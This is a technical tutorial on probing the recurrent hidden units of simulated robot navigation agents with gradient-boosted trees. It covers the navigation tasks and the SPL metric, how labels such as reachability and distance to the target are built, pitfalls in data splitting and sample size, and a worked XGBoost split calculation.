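# Probing the hidden units of navigation agents with gradient-boosted trees

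## Navigation agents, their hidden units and what a probe measures

A navigation agent is a neural network that takes camera images and a goal as input and chooses a robot's movements one step at a time. Developers often train the network end to end, usually in simulated houses. They reward it for reaching goals but don't specify what it should compute along the way. This can produce a competent agent without anyone knowing whether anything inside it represents the table in front of it or the remaining distance to its goal.

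Probing is one way to find out what an agent's hidden units encode. A researcher records the units' values while the agent moves, then trains a second, simpler model that uses those numbers to predict something a person can name. *What Do Navigation Agents Learn About Their Environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) introduces one such method, iSEE, short for Interpretability System for Embodied agEnts. "Embodied" means that the agent acts through a real or simulated body. The second model in iSEE is a gradient-boosted tree, which adds together the outputs of many small decision trees.

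### Two tasks and one score

The agents in the 2022 study perform one of two tasks. In PointNav, the goal is a place. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard form, in which the agent starts in an unfamiliar building without a map and has to reach coordinates such as five metres north and three metres west of its starting point. It has colour images, depth images or both, and a position sensor called GPS+Compass. It can move forward 0.25 m, turn 30° left or right, or issue a "done" command. The episode succeeds if the agent issues that command within 0.2 m of the goal and within 500 steps.

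In ObjectNav, the goal is a kind of object, such as "chair", and any chair will do. Research groups interpreted the task inconsistently until a working group proposed common rules in *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020). The agent must issue a stop action within about 1 m of the object's surface, at a spot where the agent's body fits and with the object in view. Initially, one visible pixel is enough. A looser variant only requires that the object would be visible from that spot if the agent's camera were turned the right way.

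Dwivedi and colleagues trained their agents in AllenAct, an open-source framework for this kind of research. The experiments in *AllenAct* (Weihs, Salvador and colleagues, 2020) used the 0.2 m limit for PointNav and required ObjectNav agents to stop within 1.0 m of the target while looking at it.

For probing, the important difference between the tasks is the input. A PointNav agent receives the displacement to its goal in its observations, so if a probe can recover the distance to the goal from the agent's memory, the network may have done little more than pass an input along. The same finding would be more interesting for an ObjectNav agent, which is told only the goal object's category and has to work out from images where the object is and how far away.

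Success alone is a crude measure, since an agent that wanders through every room before it finds the chair scores as well as one that walks straight to it. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, therefore proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL:

$$
\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_N}{N},
\qquad
s_i =
\begin{cases}
\ell_i / \max(p_i, \ell_i) & \text{if the agent succeeds}\\
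0 & \text{if it fails}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $N$ is the number of test episodes, $s_i$ is the score of episode $i$, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest walkable route from start to goal, and $p_i$ is the length of the route the agent took. If the agent succeeds after walking 8 m when the shortest route was 5 m, the episode scores 5/8, or 0.625. A failed episode scores 0, however close the agent came to the goal. The maximum in the denominator keeps the ratio from exceeding 1, which could otherwise happen when the agent stops at the near edge of the zone that counts as success.

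SPL combines success rate and path efficiency in one number, so agents that behave differently can get the same score. An agent scores 0.5 if it fails half the time and otherwise takes the shortest route, or if it always succeeds but travels twice as far as it needs to. When disabling part of an agent lowers its SPL, the success rate is needed to tell whether the agent fails more often, takes longer routes, or both.

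Batra and colleagues list further weaknesses. Turning on the spot adds nothing to $p_i$, so an agent that spins in a full circle before every move loses no SPL. The score is also noisy. Suppose an agent's routes are all nearly identical, with a ratio of 0.9, but it sometimes stops just inside the limit and sometimes just outside it. Each episode then scores 0.9 or 0, and if the two are equally likely, the average over 100 episodes still has a standard error of 0.045. A small drop in SPL over a few dozen episodes is therefore very weak evidence that an agent has become worse.

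A low SPL in ObjectNav does not necessarily mean bad navigation either. The formula compares the agent's path with the shortest route to the nearest object of the right kind, and taking that route requires already knowing the house. An agent that starts beside one chair and stops at another across the building succeeds but gets a low SPL. *On-policy Object Goal Navigation with Exploration Bonuses* (Maia, 2023) cites a human benchmark on one ObjectNav challenge in which people succeeded 93% of the time with an SPL of only 0.43. The AllenAct baseline agent reached 26% success and an SPL of 0.11 on a different ObjectNav challenge from 2021, so the results are not directly comparable. PointNav with a perfect position sensor was far easier, and the winner of the 2019 challenge had already scored 0.948 with colour and depth images.

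### From image to movement

At every time step the agent of the 2022 study takes in an image and the goal, updates its memory, and chooses a movement.

An image encoder first turns the picture into a block of numbers. Dwivedi and colleagues studied agents with two different encoders, a ResNet (a deep convolutional network with shortcut connections between its layers) and a plainer convolutional network they call SimpleConv. A second component, the goal embedding, turns the goal into numbers. For ObjectNav it is a table with one learned row per object category, so the word "chair" selects the chair row.

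Maia gives layer sizes for the AllenAct baseline, which closely resembles these agents but has a depth camera and operates in RoboTHOR, a set of simulated apartments. Its ResNet turns each image into 512 feature maps of 7 × 7 cells, and smaller convolutional layers compress them to 32 maps. The network copies the 32 numbers of the goal embedding into each of the 49 cells, so that every region of the image is paired with a description of what the agent is looking for. Further layers combine the image features with the goal embedding and merge in the depth images. The output is a list of 32 × 49 = 1,568 numbers that describes the current view in relation to the current goal and contains no information about the past.

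The past enters through the gated recurrent unit, or GRU. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, devised it for sentences, but it works for any sequence. The GRU holds a vector $h_t$, the hidden state, and each number in that vector is a hidden unit. The agents of the 2022 study have 512 of them. Write $x_t$ for the combined image and goal numbers at step $t$. The GRU computes

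$$
\begin{aligned}
r_t &= \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1})\\
z_t &= \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1})\\
\tilde{h}_t &= \tanh\big(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1})\big)\\
h_t &= z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1-z_t)\odot \tilde{h}_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ hold the learned weights, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. (PyTorch, the software library under AllenAct, adds constant terms and applies $r_t$ just after the multiplication by $U$ instead of before it. The gates do the same jobs.)

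The reset gate, the vector $r_t$, controls how much of the old hidden state goes into the candidate $\tilde{h}_t$, the proposed new hidden state. When the reset gate is near 0, the candidate depends almost entirely on the present input. The update gate $z_t$ sets the mix of old value and candidate separately for each unit. A unit keeps its old value at $z = 1$ and takes the candidate value at $z = 0$.

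If a unit's update gate stays at 0.5, about a thousandth of its old value is left after ten steps. If the gate stays at 0.99, about 90% is left after ten steps and more than a third after a hundred. Because each unit has its own gates, Cho and colleagues expected some units to specialise in short-term dependencies and others in long-term ones. In a navigation agent, one unit could hold information about what is in view now while another holds information from much earlier in the episode. The equations also keep every unit between −1 and 1 if the memory starts at zero, because each new value is a weighted average of the old value and a tanh output.

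Two linear layers take the hidden state as input. The policy layer computes one weighted sum of the 512 units for each possible movement and converts the sums into probabilities. The value layer computes a single weighted sum, which estimates future reward and is used only in training. Anything the agent has seen, now or fifty steps ago, can influence its next movement only through these 512 numbers, so the hidden state is an obvious place to probe.

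The reward gives some idea of what to look for in the hidden units. In the RoboTHOR baseline that Maia describes, the agent earns 10 points for success and one point for every metre of progress along the shortest route to the target, and loses 0.01 for each step. A forward step of 0.25 m straight along that route is worth 0.24. An accurate estimate of future reward would have to vary with the distance left, so training somewhat favours hidden states that carry information about it. But the reward doesn't require a single unit to encode distance, and the information could just as well be spread over hundreds of units.

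Agents of this size and design are no longer typical. Many newer systems build on large vision-language models, which are networks trained on images and text together. *Uni-NaVid* (2024), for example, describes a single video-based model that searches for objects and answers questions about a building while moving through it. Researchers have begun to probe such models too, but the small recurrent agent has the advantage that its entire memory fits in one short vector.

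### The surrogate and its two questions

A concept, in this setting, is any quantity that a person can name and a simulator can measure at each time step. Dwivedi and colleagues use, among others, the visibility of the target and what they call reachability, meaning whether the agent could stand at a given nearby place, such as two grid steps straight ahead. A probe is a model that takes the hidden state $h_t$ and predicts the value $c_t$ of such a concept at the same moment:

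$$
\hat{c}_t = g(h_t)
$$

The researcher fits $g$ to recorded pairs of hidden states and concept values, then scores its predictions on held-out pairs. The agent's weights do not change.

The choice of $g$ limits what the probe can find. A linear probe can only use a weighted sum of the units. If two units have the same sign when an obstacle is ahead and opposite signs when the way is clear, no weighted sum of the two separates these cases, but a small decision tree can do so by checking the sign of each unit in turn. Boosted trees can therefore find combinations that a linear probe misses. A poor score with either probe is ambiguous, because the information may be absent or may be in a form that probe cannot use.

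The literature also calls the simple model a surrogate, which can be misleading. In much work on explaining learned policies, a surrogate is a decision tree that copies the agent's behaviour. Researchers record what the agent observed and did, fit a tree that chooses the same actions, and read its branches as rules. Such a tree could control the robot. The trees in iSEE instead model the link between the hidden units and a concept. They take the hidden units as input and output an estimate, such as "1.8 m to the target", so they could not control the robot. A tree like this can be very accurate without explaining why the agent turned left.

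Much of the idea behind iSEE comes from work on image classifiers. One early technique found the images that gave a unit its highest values, and a person then guessed what those images had in common. Network Dissection (2017) replaced the guess with labels. It compared the parts of an image where a unit responds strongly with the parts that people had labelled, for example as "lamp" or "grass". Neither technique transfers easily to a GRU, where a unit's value depends on the whole episode so far and has no location in the image. Researchers who study embodied agents had also trained linear decoders to recover facts about the surroundings from an agent's internal values. iSEE combines labelled concepts with decoding, and uses boosted trees instead of weighted sums.

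Dwivedi and colleagues test whether an agent's hidden state encodes a given concept and identify which units carry that information. They released a script for each analysis. The first compares how well the tree predicts the concept from a trained agent's hidden units with how well it does so from the units of an untrained agent of the same design. The second uses SHAP, a technique that divides each prediction into shares and assigns one share to each input.

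Here, "encodes" means only that a certain kind of model can recover the concept from the hidden units' activations. The colour of the walls might well be recoverable because the image encoder passes it along, even if the agent's movements never depend on it. Testing whether the agent relies on a unit requires interfering with that unit while the agent is moving, which Dwivedi and colleagues also did.

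## Recording activations and labelling them with obstacles and distances

A probe learns from a table with one row for each time step. In each row, 512 columns hold the activations of the agent's hidden units, and the other columns hold labels, which are facts about that time step, such as the distance to the target.

To fill in a row, the researcher saves the hidden state $h_t$, then looks up the true state of the world in the simulator, which stores the positions of the agent and every object. In a real apartment, someone would have to measure the distance from the robot to the chair hundreds of times per episode. The ObjectNav data that Dwivedi and colleagues released comes from iTHOR, a collection of furnished single rooms in the AI2-THOR simulator.

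### The concepts

The concepts in the 2022 study come to 46 labels per row, and 36 of those concern reachability.

| Concept | What the label records at a time step |
|---|---|
| Distance to the target | How far the target is from the agent |
| Direction to the target | The angle at which the target lies, relative to the agent |
| Target visibility | 1 if the agent's camera has the target in view, otherwise 0 |
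| Target area | How much of the image the target covers, in pixels |
| Distance from the start | How far the agent is from where the episode began |
| Direction from the start | The angle at which the agent now lies, relative to its starting point |
| Visit history (three labels) | Whether the agent has been here before, in three versions |
| Collision | 1 if an obstacle stopped the agent's movement, otherwise 0 |
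| Reachability (36 labels) | 1 if the agent could stand at a given spot near it, otherwise 0 |

Several of these labels can be defined in more than one way. When the target in ObjectNav is a chair, any chair counts, so a room with two chairs has two distances to the target. If the label uses the nearer chair, the direction to the target flips by 180° in a single step as the agent crosses the midpoint between them. Straight-line distance and walking distance can also differ a lot when a kitchen counter stands between the agent and the target.

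AI2-THOR marks an object as visible if some part of it is in the camera's frame, nothing blocks a ray from the camera to it, and it is within a set distance, 1.5 m by default. At the default setting, a chair in plain view 3 m away is labelled not visible, so a probe trained on this label would partly be predicting distance. The pixel count comes from the simulator's instance segmentation frame, an image showing which pixels belong to which object. It has no distance cut-off, but it still varies with distance, since a chair twice as far away covers about a quarter as many pixels. When the target is in view, a probe could estimate the distance from apparent size alone.

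A visit-history label must define what counts as the same place. An agent that returns to a doorway facing the other way is in the same position with a new view. This counts as a second visit only if the label ignores the agent's heading.

### Turning obstacles into 36 labels

Reachability labels record whether the agent can reach particular spots around it. "An obstacle ahead" would be too vague a label, because the obstacle could be a wall or a footstool, near or far. In the study, the spots lie every 30° on three circles around the agent, with radii of 2, 4 and 6 grid steps, which gives 36 labels. In the data that Dwivedi and colleagues released, the column `reachable_R=2_theta=000` refers to the spot two grid steps straight ahead.

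A grid step is very probably 0.25 m. In AI2-THOR, the gridSize setting fixes both the length of a move and the spacing of the grid, and the documentation's example sets it to 0.25 m. Weihs and colleagues also used forward steps of 0.25 m in all their AllenAct experiments. With that value, the circles have radii of 0.5 m, 1.0 m and 1.5 m, so the labels describe the agent's immediate surroundings rather than the layout of the room.

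The AI2-THOR simulator's GetReachablePositions command returns the coordinates of the grid positions where the agent can stand. The five simulated houses in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) have between 128 and 681 such positions on a 0.25 m grid. Each position represents a 0.0625 m² square, so the agent can stand on roughly 8 to 43 m² of floor, depending on the house.

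Let $Q$ be this list of positions. Suppose the agent is at floor coordinates $(x, z)$ and its heading is $\varphi$, measured clockwise from the $z$ axis. For a spot $R$ grid steps away at angle $\theta$ from the heading, with grid size $g$, the label is

$$
p = \big(x + Rg\sin(\varphi+\theta),\; z + Rg\cos(\varphi+\theta)\big),
\qquad
c =
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if some } q \in Q \text{ has } \lVert p-q\rVert \le g/\sqrt{2}\\
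0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The tolerance $g/\sqrt{2}$ is half the diagonal of a grid cell, or about 0.177 m when $g$ is 0.25 m. On open floor, no spot is further than this from its nearest grid point, so every spot gets the label 1. A smaller tolerance would mark some free spots as blocked.

For an agent at $(0, 0)$ facing along the $z$ axis, the nearest spot straight ahead is at $(0, 0.50)$, which is itself a grid point. Its neighbours are 0.25 m away, outside the tolerance, so the label depends only on that point. The spot at 30° on the same circle is at $(0.25, 0.43)$. Its label depends on the grid point $(0.25, 0.50)$, which is 0.07 m away, while $(0.25, 0.25)$ is 0.183 m away, just outside the tolerance. On the middle circle, the spot at 30° is at $(0.50, 0.87)$ and has two grid points within the tolerance. Its label is 1 if the agent could stand at either one.

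The agent doesn't always stand on a grid point. AI2-THOR has an option that snaps the agent back to the grid after each move, but researchers have to turn it off to allow diagonal movement. A 0.25 m step at 30° to the grid then ends between grid points. Some set-ups also add noise. *ProcTHOR* (2022), which trains agents in computer-generated houses, varies the size of each turn randomly around 30° with a standard deviation of 0.5°. The tolerance keeps the label usable in these cases, but it can also assign a 1 to a spot up to 0.177 m inside the area that furniture makes unusable.

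A spot can be reachable even if the direct path to it is blocked. If a sofa stands in front of the agent and there is free floor behind it, the label for 1.5 m straight ahead can be 1, since the agent could walk around the sofa. The labels on the inner circle come closest to showing whether an obstacle is in the way.

Most of the spots are also out of sight. A 90° field of view, the default for AI2-THOR's standard agent, covers only three of the twelve directions, which leaves 27 of the 36 spots outside it. To predict those 27, a probe needs information from the agent's memory or has to guess from what the agent can see. Some are easy to predict. After two forward steps, for example, the spot two grid steps behind the agent is certainly reachable, because the agent was just there. A high score for that label may only mean that the hidden state reflects recent forward movement.

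### Taking every agent along the same routes

An agent left to steer itself produces poor data for some concepts. An agent that has learned to navigate well seldom runs into anything, so the table contains few collisions. An untrained agent may spend a whole episode pressed against one wall, so its distance to the target hardly changes.

The 2022 study therefore forced all the agents along routes that people had made in advance, which included deliberate collisions. The 59 training episodes gave about 28,000 rows and the 42 validation episodes about 20,000, or around 475 time steps per episode in both sets.

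A forced agent updates its hidden state as usual, but the simulator carries out the movement from the human route instead of the one the agent chose. In agents of the kind described above, the GRU does not receive the last movement as input, so only the next observation can indicate that the agent's choice was overridden.

The main benefit is a fair comparison between agents. Every agent passes the same furniture at the same moments, so the labels are identical for a ResNet agent, a SimpleConv agent and an untrained baseline. If a probe does better on one agent, an easier route can't be the reason.

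Long, wandering routes also separate concepts that would otherwise be correlated. When an agent walks straight from start to goal, its distance from the start grows with every step, so a hidden unit that only counted steps would predict that distance very well. A 475-step route through a single room almost has to double back. When it does, the step count keeps rising while the distance falls, so a probe can no longer use one in place of the other.

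A drawback of forcing the agent along a human route is that it ends up in situations it would have avoided. Suppose it has learned in training to turn away whenever a wall is half a metre ahead. If the human route takes it into the wall, perhaps several times, its memory may settle into values that never occurred in training. Similarly, a successful agent issues its stop command at the target and the episode ends, but a forced agent may pass the target and continue for hundreds of steps.

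This could bias the probe's score in either direction. Unfamiliar hidden states might carry less information than usual, but the human route might also take the agent past corners and obstacles it would never have approached, and so put more varied information into its memory. The score describes what the hidden state carries on routes that people chose, and extending it to the agent's own routes requires further evidence. An easy check would be to record some episodes in which the agent steers itself and test the same trees on those rows.

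*Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* fixes only the agent's starting position and heading in each test episode, using the same 25 combinations in every evaluation house, and then lets the agent choose its movements. Recording a probe's data this way would keep the agent's behaviour natural, but two agents could take different routes from their first movement on, so their labels would no longer match row by row.

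### Matching a label to its moment

Activations and labels are easy to misalign by one time step. According to AI2-THOR's *environment state* page, the data that the simulator returns after an action describe the world after that action. If a script computes $h_t$ from the current image, sends the next movement to the simulator, and records the labels that come back, each row pairs the hidden state at step $t$ with the world at step $t+1$.

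If the labels are one step out of sync with the images, the distance labels are wrong by at most 0.25 m, but the reachability labels are affected much more. When the agent turns by 30°, the spot that was straight ahead moves 30° to one side, so every label on the circle takes its neighbour's previous value. A probe might then appear to show that the agent represents obstacles slightly to the left of where they are. Taking the labels from the same simulator response as the image prevents this error.

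Collisions are harder to label because they happen between two time steps. In *ProcTHOR*, a forward move that would cause a collision fails and leaves the agent where it was. The agent's first evidence of this is the next image, which shows the same view as the last one. So $h_{t+1}$ is the earliest hidden state that can encode the collision, and it can do so only if the memory still holds enough of the previous view for the network to detect that nothing has changed.

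If the same label is attached to $h_t$, the probe instead tests whether $h_t$ encodes that the agent is about to collide. The agent cannot know this on a forced route, because a person chose the movement. Its memory may well encode the wall ahead, but it cannot encode whether the route goes forward into the wall or turns away. A low score for collisions might therefore mean that the agent keeps no record of them, or only that the label is one row too early.

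### Angles that wrap around

Directions are difficult to use as regression labels because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction but far apart as numbers. A regression tree groups similar hidden states and, in the simplest case, predicts the average of their labels. If half of a group is labelled 359° and the other half 1°, the average is 180°, which is the opposite direction. Measuring angles from −180° to 180° only moves the jump in values to directly behind the agent.

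A better method is to predict the sine and cosine of the angle with two separate models and recover the angle from the pair:

$$
\hat\theta = \operatorname{atan2}\big(\widehat{\sin\theta},\, \widehat{\cos\theta}\big)
$$

For 359° and 1°, the average sine is 0 and the average cosine is nearly 1, which correctly gives an angle of 0°. The error should also be the shorter distance around the circle, $\min(|d|, 360^\circ - |d|)$, where $d$ is the difference between the predicted and true angles.

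Even then, direction means little at very short distances. At the start of an episode, the agent is zero metres from its starting point, so the direction from the start is undefined. If it later passes close to that point, one step can change the angle by almost 180°. It makes sense to exclude such rows or give them less weight when scoring direction.

### Splitting by row, by episode or by room

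Choosing the held-out rows at random, as is usual when testing a probe, would be a serious error here because consecutive rows of an episode are nearly identical. If row 200 goes into training and row 201 into testing, the probe can do well by matching row 201 to row 200 and reusing its label. Boosted trees are flexible enough to do this, and they would score very well even if the hidden units had no consistent relation to distance.

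The study removes these near-copies by keeping whole episodes together, using 59 for training and 42 for validation. The agent's memory resets at the start of each episode, so it carries nothing over from one to the next.

Episodes in the same room share walls and furniture. A probe might learn that hidden states produced by a view of the green sofa go with a distance of about 2 m, which holds only in that room. A stricter test of whether the agent has a general code for distance would keep all episodes from a room on the same side of the train-test split. Ideally the test rooms would also be new to the agent, since its image encoder may have adapted to the rooms it was trained in.

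The train/test split should be as strict as the claim requires. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* holds out 20% of the reachable positions in each house and draws its starting points from those positions, which tests new starts in a given house. The same rule would be lenient for a probe, because a held-out position will usually have a training position 0.25 m away with almost the same view.

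Collecting separate episodes is simpler, but a researcher who has only one long recording can cut it into blocks and discard the rows between the training and test blocks. The gap has to be longer than the agent's memory. Some hidden units may hold a value for a hundred steps or more, so 10 or 20 rows would not be enough.

### How many observations 20,000 rows are worth

Rows within an episode are not independent, even when the data is split correctly. An agent that turns in a full circle on the spot takes twelve steps and adds twelve rows to the table, all with the same distance to the target, so together they provide little more information about distance than one row would.

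The loss can be estimated. Suppose the label and the probe's prediction were unrelated, and ask how large a correlation $r$ between them could arise by chance. Rescale both to mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that in each of them the correlation between rows $k$ steps apart is $\rho^k$. The correlation between label and prediction is the average of their products over $n$ rows. For a long series, its variance is approximately

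$$
\operatorname{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n}\Big(1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\rho^{2k}\Big) = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}
$$

With independent rows the variance would be $1/n$. The dependent rows are therefore worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

$$
n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho^2}{1+\rho^2}
$$

If $\rho = 0.95$, the correlation between two rows falls to half after about 14 steps. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.9025 and the fraction is 0.0975/1.9025, or about 0.051. The 20,000 validation rows are equivalent to about 1,000 independent observations, or 24 per episode. At $\rho = 0.99$, they are equivalent to about 200.

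The smaller effective sample makes weak correlations less convincing. With 20,000 independent rows, the standard error of a chance correlation is 0.007, so a correlation of 0.05 would be seven standard errors from zero. With 1,000, the standard error is 0.031, and the same correlation could easily be due to chance. If the same factor applies to the training data, its 28,000 rows are worth about 1,400, fewer than three for each of the 512 hidden units, so a flexible probe could easily fit chance patterns.

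The reduction differs between concepts. If the label and prediction have different step-to-step correlations, the product of those correlations replaces $\rho^2$. Reachability straight ahead can change with every turn, so its rows are closer to independent than those for distance from the start. Collisions are brief, and their number is more likely to be the limit. Anything that stays fixed throughout an episode, such as the kind of object the agent is looking for, has at most 42 independent values in the validation set, however many rows there are.

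The formula is only a rough guide, since real correlations rarely fall off as neatly as it assumes. Resampling whole episodes is a safer way to estimate the uncertainty. The researcher can draw 42 validation episodes at random with replacement, compute the score on all their rows, and repeat this a thousand times to see how much the score varies. If several episodes share a room, the researcher should resample rooms instead.

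## Training a gradient-boosted tree to predict a concept

Dwivedi and colleagues train a separate probe for each concept on the table of activations and labels. They use XGBoost, an open-source library for gradient-boosted trees.

### From one tree to many

A decision tree makes its prediction through a series of yes/no comparisons, each involving a single hidden unit. The first comparison might be whether unit 40 is below 0.05. If it is, the row goes down the left branch, and otherwise the right. Each branch leads to another comparison or to a leaf, which holds a number that is the prediction for every row that ends there. According to the decision-tree notes from Stanford's machine learning course CS229, the prediction is usually the average label of the training rows in the leaf, or their most common class if the label is a category.

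A small tree can output only a few different values, which is too coarse for a quantity such as distance. Boosting adds up many trees, fitting each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones. Suppose four rows have distances of 1.0, 1.2, 2.8 and 3.0 m, and the model starts by predicting the average, 2.0 m, for each. If the first tree separates the first two rows from the last two, the average errors in the two groups are −0.9 m and +0.9 m, and the tree outputs these as corrections. Boosting adds only a fraction of each correction, called the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.3, the predictions move to 1.73 m and 2.27 m. If every tree made the same split, less than 3% of the original 0.9 m error would be left after ten trees. Because each step is small, later trees can use other units to reduce the remaining error.

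### The value of a leaf and the gain of a split

XGBoost has to decide which comparisons to make and what number to put in each leaf. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, derive both from one objective. Let $x_i$ be the hidden state in row $i$, $c_i$ its label, and $a_i$ the sum of the trees so far. The new tree $f$ should minimise

$$
\sum_i \ell\big(c_i,\, a_i + f(x_i)\big) + \gamma T + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_j^2
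$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is, $T$ is the number of leaves in the new tree, and $w_j$ is the value in leaf $j$. The constant $\gamma$ is the penalty for each leaf, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large leaf values.

The loss can be an awkward function, so XGBoost replaces it with a parabola that has the same slope and curvature at the current prediction. It needs two numbers per row, the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to $a_i$. Chen and Guestrin write $h_i$ for the second, but $s_i$ avoids confusion with the hidden state:

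$$
g_i = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_i}, \qquad s_i = \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial a_i^2}
$$

For a yes/no concept, $a_i$ is the log-odds and $p_i = \sigma(a_i)$ is the predicted probability that the label is 1. The logistic loss gives $g_i = p_i - c_i$ and $s_i = p_i(1-p_i)$. For a continuous concept, the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(a_i - c_i)^2$ gives $g_i = a_i - c_i$ and $s_i = 1$.

Let $G$ be the sum of the $g_i$ in a leaf and $H$ the sum of the $s_i$. Adding $w$ to the predictions of those rows changes the objective by about $Gw + \tfrac{1}{2}(H+\lambda)w^2$, apart from the charge for the leaf. This parabola is lowest at

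$$
w^* = -\frac{G}{H+\lambda}
$$

and its value there is $-\tfrac{1}{2}G^2/(H+\lambda)$. With squared error and $\lambda = 0$, $w^*$ is the average error of the rows in the leaf, as in the distance example.

To judge a split, XGBoost compares the improvement from the two new leaves with the improvement from leaving their rows together. Write $V(G, H) = G^2/(H+\lambda)$ for twice the improvement that one leaf brings. Then

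$$
\text{gain} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,V(G_L, H_L) + V(G_R, H_R) - V(G_L + G_R,\; H_L + H_R)\,\big] - \gamma
$$

The subscripts stand for the left and right leaves. The library cannot try every possible tree, so it picks the split with the highest gain, then does the same within each new leaf.

### One split by hand

Suppose we have six time steps and a single hidden unit. The label is 1 if the spot straight ahead is blocked and 0 if it is free. (The released data use 1 for a reachable spot, which would only swap the signs.) The model starts with a probability of 0.5 for every time step, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$.

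| Unit value | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | free | free | free | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| $g_i$ | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| $s_i$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

There are five places to split the sorted values. For the middle one, between −0.1 and 0.2, the left side has $G = 1.5$ and $H = 0.75$, and the right side has $G = -1.5$ and $H = 0.75$. The gradients of all six rows cancel, so the last term in the brackets is zero:

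$$
\text{gain} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1.5^2}{1.75} + \frac{1.5^2}{1.75} - 0\right] \approx 1.286
$$

Moving the split one row to either side lowers the gain to 0.583, and moving it two rows lowers it to 0.156. XGBoost therefore chooses the middle split, and the leaf values are

$$
w_{\text{free}} = -\frac{1.5}{0.75+1} \approx -0.857, \qquad w_{\text{blocked}} = \frac{1.5}{0.75+1} \approx +0.857
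$$

With a learning rate of 0.3, the log-odds of the blocked rows rise from 0 to 0.257, which is a probability of about 0.56. The free rows fall to about 0.44. If the next tree makes the same split, its gradients are smaller because the predictions are slightly better, and the blocked rows rise to about 0.62.

The penalty has a large effect here because there are so few rows. Without it, the leaf values would be −2 and +2. With a hundred times as many rows in the same pattern, $G$ and $H$ would both be a hundred times larger, and the leaf values would be about −1.97 and +1.97 even with $\lambda = 1$.

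XGBoost would not make this split at its default settings. Its min_child_weight setting requires $H$ to be at least 1 in each new leaf, and $H$ is only 0.75. At a probability of 0.5, each row contributes 0.25, so a leaf needs at least four rows. At a probability of 0.9, each row contributes only 0.09, so a leaf needs at least twelve. The rule makes it harder to split groups of rows that the model already predicts with confidence.

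### The settings in the 2022 study

Dwivedi and colleagues use trees with a depth of 10, so a row passes through at most ten comparisons in each tree. They use logistic loss for yes/no concepts, such as reachability, and squared error for continuous ones, such as distance. Training and evaluating a model takes about 8 seconds, so models for all 46 labels of one agent take about six minutes.

Neither the paper nor the front page of the code repository gives the number of trees. It can't be inferred from XGBoost's defaults either, because the two main Python interfaces use different ones, 10 trees and 100. At a learning rate of 0.3, ten trees may be far too few for the best fit, while a hundred can be enough to fit chance patterns in the training episodes. Anyone repeating the study would need to take the number from the script or stop adding trees when the score on held-out episodes stops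 improving.

A depth of 10 is large for this amount of data. A tree that deep can have $2^{10}$, or 1,024, leaves, compared with 64 at XGBoost's default depth of 6. With all 1,024 leaves, the 28,000 training rows average about 27 per leaf. But rows from the same episode are so alike that all 28,000 may carry only as much information as about 1,400 independent rows, which is fewer than two per leaf. The score on the training rows is therefore almost meaningless, and even a held-out score needs controls to rule out an overly powerful probe.

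XGBoost can also limit overfitting by building each tree from a random subset of the rows or columns. Chen and Guestrin say that, according to user feedback, sampling columns works better. That is likely true for this table too, because rows from adjacent time steps are nearly identical. If a random half of the rows is left out, most of them still have a near-copy among the remaining rows.

The repository installs a version of XGBoost that runs on graphics processors. *XGBoost* (2018), a later paper on the library, explains that this version sorts each unit's values into quantile bins and considers only the boundaries between bins as thresholds. With 256 bins, the current default, each bin holds about 109 of the 28,000 rows. The first split in a tree then has about 130,000 candidates across the 512 units, while an exact search could have up to 14 million.

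### What a correlation of 0.45 or an AUC of 0.75 means

The study scores its models on the validation episodes, using the correlation between predictions and labels for continuous concepts and the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for yes/no concepts. The correlation is 1 if predictions and labels rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes AUC as the likelihood that a classifier gives a higher probability to an example labeled 1 than to one labeled 0. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

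A correlation of 0.45 between the probe's predictions and the labels is clear evidence of a relation, but the predictions would be a poor basis for steering a robot. Even after the best linear rescaling, they account for only about a fifth of the variance in the labels (0.45² ≈ 0.20). If distances to the target have a standard deviation of 1 m, always guessing the average distance would give a typical error of 1 m, and the probe would reduce this to 0.89 m. The correlation is still unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the 20,000 validation rows carry only as much information as 200 independent ones, a chance correlation has a standard error of about 0.07, and 0.45 is more than six times that.

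Correlation also ignores some errors. A probe that always overestimates the distance by a metre can still score 1. Pooling episodes from rooms of different sizes causes a more serious problem. A probe that could only tell large rooms from small ones would predict longer distances in the large rooms and get a positive score, even if it didn't follow the agent's progress within a room. Computing the correlation within each episode as well would expose this.

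An AUC of 0.75 means that the probe correctly ranks a random pair of one blocked and one free time step three times out of four. If the predictions for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width and the groups are equally common, the best threshold classifies about 68% of time steps correctly, and the correlation between prediction and label is about 0.43. An AUC of 0.75 is therefore about as strong a result as a correlation of 0.45, although 0.75 looks much better.

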